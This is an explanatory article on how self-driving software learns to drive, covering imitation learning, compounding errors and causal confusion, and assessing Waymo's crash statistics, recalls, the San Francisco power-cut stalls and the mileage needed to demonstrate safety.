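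In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor readings into a path or into steering and braking, and training adjusts the whole network at once. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described Tesla's system this way in October 2025. He argued that a list of objects leaves out things a planner needs, such as whether the birds beside a road are about to cross it or just standing there. Such a network learns largely by imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. It copies drivers' actions without copying how their brains produce them. Nobody specifies what it must represent about the road, so its world model, if it has one, is hard to inspect.

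Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the leading American robotaxi service, combines the two designs. According to the company's December 2025 description, one network merges camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and another, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, maps the surroundings and proposes paths for the car. Waymo can train these parts together, but the system still represents objects and lanes explicitly, and a separate layer checks the proposed paths.

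Companies also train networks to simulate the road. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates the camera and lidar readings a car would receive after a chosen manoeuvre. Engineers can use it to create scenes the fleet has hardly ever recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The simulator is a full world model, but it helps to train and test the driving software and doesn't have to run in the car.

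A learned simulator can still be wrong about how people react. Recordings mostly show drivers pulling into a lane after the car behind has left room, so a network trained on them may wrongly predict that the car behind will make room for anyone who pulls in.

A policy can also learn to drive without any human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple let a policy control the traffic in a simple, fast simulator for 1.6 billion kilometres. The policy then beat earlier systems on three benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. This is strong evidence that a policy can drive well among people without copying them. But the simulator gave it the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles, so the experiment didn't test whether it could work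 those out from camera images.

### Small errors that add up

A policy that copies human drivers almost perfectly can still drive badly. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell explained why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in situations that the human driver got into. A mistake can take the car somewhere the human never went, such as the edge of the lane. The policy has no examples from there, so it may make another mistake and drift further. If each bad step costs at most 1, then over T steps the extra cost compared with the human can be as high as

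εT² for a policy that only copies, or roughly uεT for one that learns to recover,

where u is the total cost of one mistake before the car is back on course.

With an error rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps (less than two minutes at ten steps a second), the first formula gives 100. If one mistake ruined every step after it, the average cost would be about 48, so the bound is the right order of magnitude for the worst case. With recovery and a u of 1, the cost is 0.1.

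In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a method for teaching a policy to recover from its mistakes. The policy drives, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the correct action, and the researchers add those examples to the training data and repeat. After 15 rounds in the racing game Super Tux Kart, the policy never fell off the track. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the expert rarely needed to recover.

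Letting a half-trained car make mistakes on public roads is dangerous, so developers create the mistakes artificially. George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, described its method in 2021. The company first trained a network to predict the path a person had driven, then continued training in a simulator where the car didn't always start on that path. The human path was still the correct answer, so the network was trained to return to it. In 2018, the Waymo researchers Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale had found that 30 million recorded examples, about 60 days of driving, weren't enough for pure imitation, so they shifted the car off course in some examples and added penalties for collisions.

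Hotz also pointed out that his simulator "can't handle counterfactuals". The other cars repeated what they had done in the recording, so they couldn't respond if the simulated car did something new. A car can learn to return to its lane in such a simulator, but it can't learn how a lorry driver will react to being cut off.

### The brake light and the red light

A policy can also learn the right action from the wrong cue. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on the recordings learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives the car, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for an obstacle. A policy trained the same way but with the dashboard covered learns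 to use the view of the road and drives well, although it had less information.

This fault is hard to see in recordings. If a driver brakes for five seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the light is already on in 49 of the 50 braking frames. A policy that follows the light is right in those 49 frames, or 98% of the time, and wrong only in the first, when braking has to begin. Like the barometer's needle, the light is a sign of the event and not its cause, and the theorem on distribution shifts implies that ordinary recordings alone aren't always enough to tell a sign from a cause.

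The dashboard example was an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments in games and simulated control tasks. In one test they printed the player's previous action on the screen of several Atari games. Expert players often repeat an action, so copying the printed action matched the recordings well, but the resulting policies played much worse than policies trained without it. Their remedy was to train a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, and then find the right subset by letting the policy play or by questioning an expert.

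Felipe Codevilla and colleagues reported a similar fault in simulated driving in the same year. A car waiting at a red light in one frame is nearly always still waiting in the next, so their network learned to keep a stopped car stopped, and it sometimes failed to move off when the light turned green. They reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which made it rely more on the scene. Training on more recordings didn't reliably help, and networks trained on the same data from different random starting values could perform very differently.

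Bansal and colleagues used a simpler remedy, hiding the car's past motion in half of their training examples. Researchers have since relied more on practice in simulators. A policy that waits for the brake light will crash there at the first obstacle, and reinforcement learning penalises it for the crash. In 2022 Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and found that adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut failures in the hardest situations by over 38%. Hao Gao and colleagues (2025) built photorealistic copies of real streets and trained a policy in them. It collided about a third as often as policies trained only by imitation. The other road users in their simulator still replayed recorded movements, so the gap Hotz described in 2021 remained.

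### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its staff compare the crash rate over these miles with that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The comparison counts every crash of a given severity, regardless of who caused it.

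| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
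| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts and assume that Waymo's crashes are Poisson events, meaning independent and random in time, and that the human rate is known exactly. They account for chance variation but not for bias in the comparison with human drivers.

Rear-end crashes fell much less than the others. The count includes Waymos that hit the car ahead and Waymos hit from behind, and better software can do more to prevent the first kind. An ordinary rear-end crash involves one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so about half of the 169 expected involvements, or 85, would be vehicles struck from behind. Even if all 88 of Waymo's rear-end crashes were caused by other drivers, those drivers would have hit Waymos about as often as they hit anyone else.

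When ChatGPT was new, the blogger apperceptive argued in *LLMs, anthropocentric thinking, accuracy, and self-driving* that driverless cars only match patterns, without an "underlying theory of social driving", so people around them would struggle to judge what the cars were about to do. The blogger predicted that the cars would prove "vastly insufficient to the task at hand". The crash figures count against that prediction in the areas where Waymo operates. They don't show whether the cars have a theory of social driving, and a confusing car could still annoy people without injuring them.

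Waymo's benchmark has several limits. The figure for all injuries assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison leaves out freeways, includes almost no snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also pools many versions of the software. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. However, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent models and 92% fewer than all cars. The comparison also omits crashes in which nobody touches the Waymo, such as one between two drivers swerving around it. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, but stalled robotaxis might cause more of these crashes than ordinary cars do.

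*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It covers federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% below the human rate, with a range of roughly 59% to 75% after allowing for chance in the 64 crashes. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

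Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The Institute's researchers depended on Waymo for the mileage. Companies don't have to publish this figure and no other company did, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. The comparison ends in 2024, before Waymo drove most of its miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data.

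The two analyses make it very likely that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than people do on the city streets where they operate. So a car can drive more safely than an average driver under those conditions without anything built like a human brain. The failures below show more about what it does need.

### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the 2019 final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

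The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to stop the car from braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had been travelling at about 44 mph, so it had covered some 360 feet since detecting her. Hard braking on a dry road could have stopped it in roughly 100 feet. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone, and it also criticised how Uber managed safety.

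The car's software lacked simple knowledge about its environment. A program that kept an object's past positions regardless of its label would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane. A program can do this, and allow for people crossing roads in the wrong place, without copying a driver's brain.

### Stopped school buses

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating a Waymo car that had driven around a school bus whose stop arm was out. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably occurred.

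Waymo explained the behavior in the recall document it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and by 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

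The cars therefore had a model of other drivers' intentions, and a change to that model caused the fault. The planner then gave the mistaken prediction priority over flashing red lights. Waymo's remedy was to change the order of priorities, which did not require the software to represent why a school bus stops.

A later case in Austin had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo stopped for a bus on 12 January and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. A policy trained to copy those drivers would have learned to pass school buses illegally.

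The recall may not have solved the problem either. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had improved the software considerably and had received no citations since March.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

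On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's software already had a rule to treat a junction with unpowered traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But at some of them, cars sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

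Suppose 800 cars each send one question an hour, and an assistant takes a minute to answer each one. About 14 assistants could keep up. If every car sends a question every five minutes, the company needs 160. With fewer, the queue keeps growing while the cars wait in the road. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, instead describes nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which could include the same car more than once. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Tables of crashes do not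 include these stoppages, retrievals and delays.

Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that such a jam is hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent, since one car may have to move before another can. The cars' environment included the rest of the fleet and the queue for human help. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. A local driver would have learned much the same from seeing that the street lights and shop windows were dark too.

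### Cones and floodwater

Waymo has had more persistent trouble with roadworks than with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 incidents from April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. In the Bay Area, seven drove between cones marking closed lanes. Either the software hadn't recognised the construction zone or it had prioritised avoiding some other hazard.

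Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed in late June. In November three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, near Burlingame, and one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. It also suspended freeway trips in other states.

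A person who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones can usually work out that workers are on the other side of it. One explanation for the repeated failures is that Waymo's software fits the arrangements in its training data and doesn't represent what cones are for. Another is that it does represent this but sometimes detects the cones too late or not at all, or gives priority to the wrong hazard, as the recall document suggests. The incidents alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. Hotz thought hand-written rules for cones were a mistake, because people aren't born knowing about cones either. But a network that learns about cones still needs examples of the unusual cases.

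In April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. The sensing worked, so the fault was in how the software responded. Waymo did not yet have a complete repair, so in the interim it used weather data and map changes to keep its cars away from places likely to flood.

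### What mileage can prove

Waymo reports serious injuries and deaths together, and says it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. The number of miles needed is easy to work out. If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN). A rate is hard to believe if it makes a clean record less than 5% likely, so the 95% upper bound is the λ for which

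e^(−λN) = 0.05, which gives λ = 3.0/N.

Crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.1 people per 100 million miles driven, counting all victims and all roads. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 3.0/(1.1 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 270 million, without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published almost the same figure in 2016. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

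Waymo's cars have now driven that distance, but their record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. With one death, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the required distance to about 430 million miles. An analyst could reasonably exclude a death that the Waymo did nothing to cause, but would then have to exclude equivalent deaths from the human figure.

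The human figure also has to be in the same units as the figure for self-driving cars. Waymo points out that American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts every crash one of its cars is in should compare its rate with the 3.3 figure. The national death rate is only a rough standard for a robotaxi, because it counts people killed and includes rural highways as well as city streets.

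Showing that a self-driving car is about as safe as a human driver takes far fewer miles than measuring how safe it is. Estimating its death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are more common than deaths and can be measured sooner, so the evidence on them is already good.

Companies also replace their software before it has driven enough miles to show from mileage alone that it is safe. The release behind the school-bus recall was in wide use for about two months, or some 18 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 17 per 100 million miles, 15 times the human average. A company therefore has to rely on simulation, tests of particular situations, and the assumption that the new version resembles the old ones. The August 2025 release turned out not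 to resemble them around school buses.

### A smaller job than a human driver's

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. They drive without supervision, but only under conditions the company has approved, whereas a human with an ordinary licence can drive anywhere in the country in any weather. Before Waymo suspended US freeway driving in November 2026, its cars operated in 13 areas, five of which allowed freeway driving, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

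Limiting the area lets a company prepare detailed maps that mark the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the car has less to work out as it drives. But the car then depends on the map being right, and a road crew can make it wrong overnight. Waymo can correct the map if the crew announces the closure, and after the spring incidents it changed how it handles planned roadworks. It gets no advance notice when police slow freeway traffic after an accident.

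Remote help narrows the task in a different way. A remote assistant answers questions or gives advice while the car does the driving, but in difficult cases the company still relies on a person to recognise what is in front of the car. A robotaxi then resembles a prosthesis, because a human brain supplies something the device lacks. How often this happens affects how strong the crash record is as evidence about the software alone, but at the hearing on the power cut Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

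All these limits reduce the number of distribution shifts the software has to handle, and so how much causal information it needs. They work best when somebody can anticipate the shift. Waymo can keep its cars off roads that are likely to flood because forecasters predict heavy rain, but it had no warning of the substation fire, and many of its cars had already stopped in the road by the time it suspended service.
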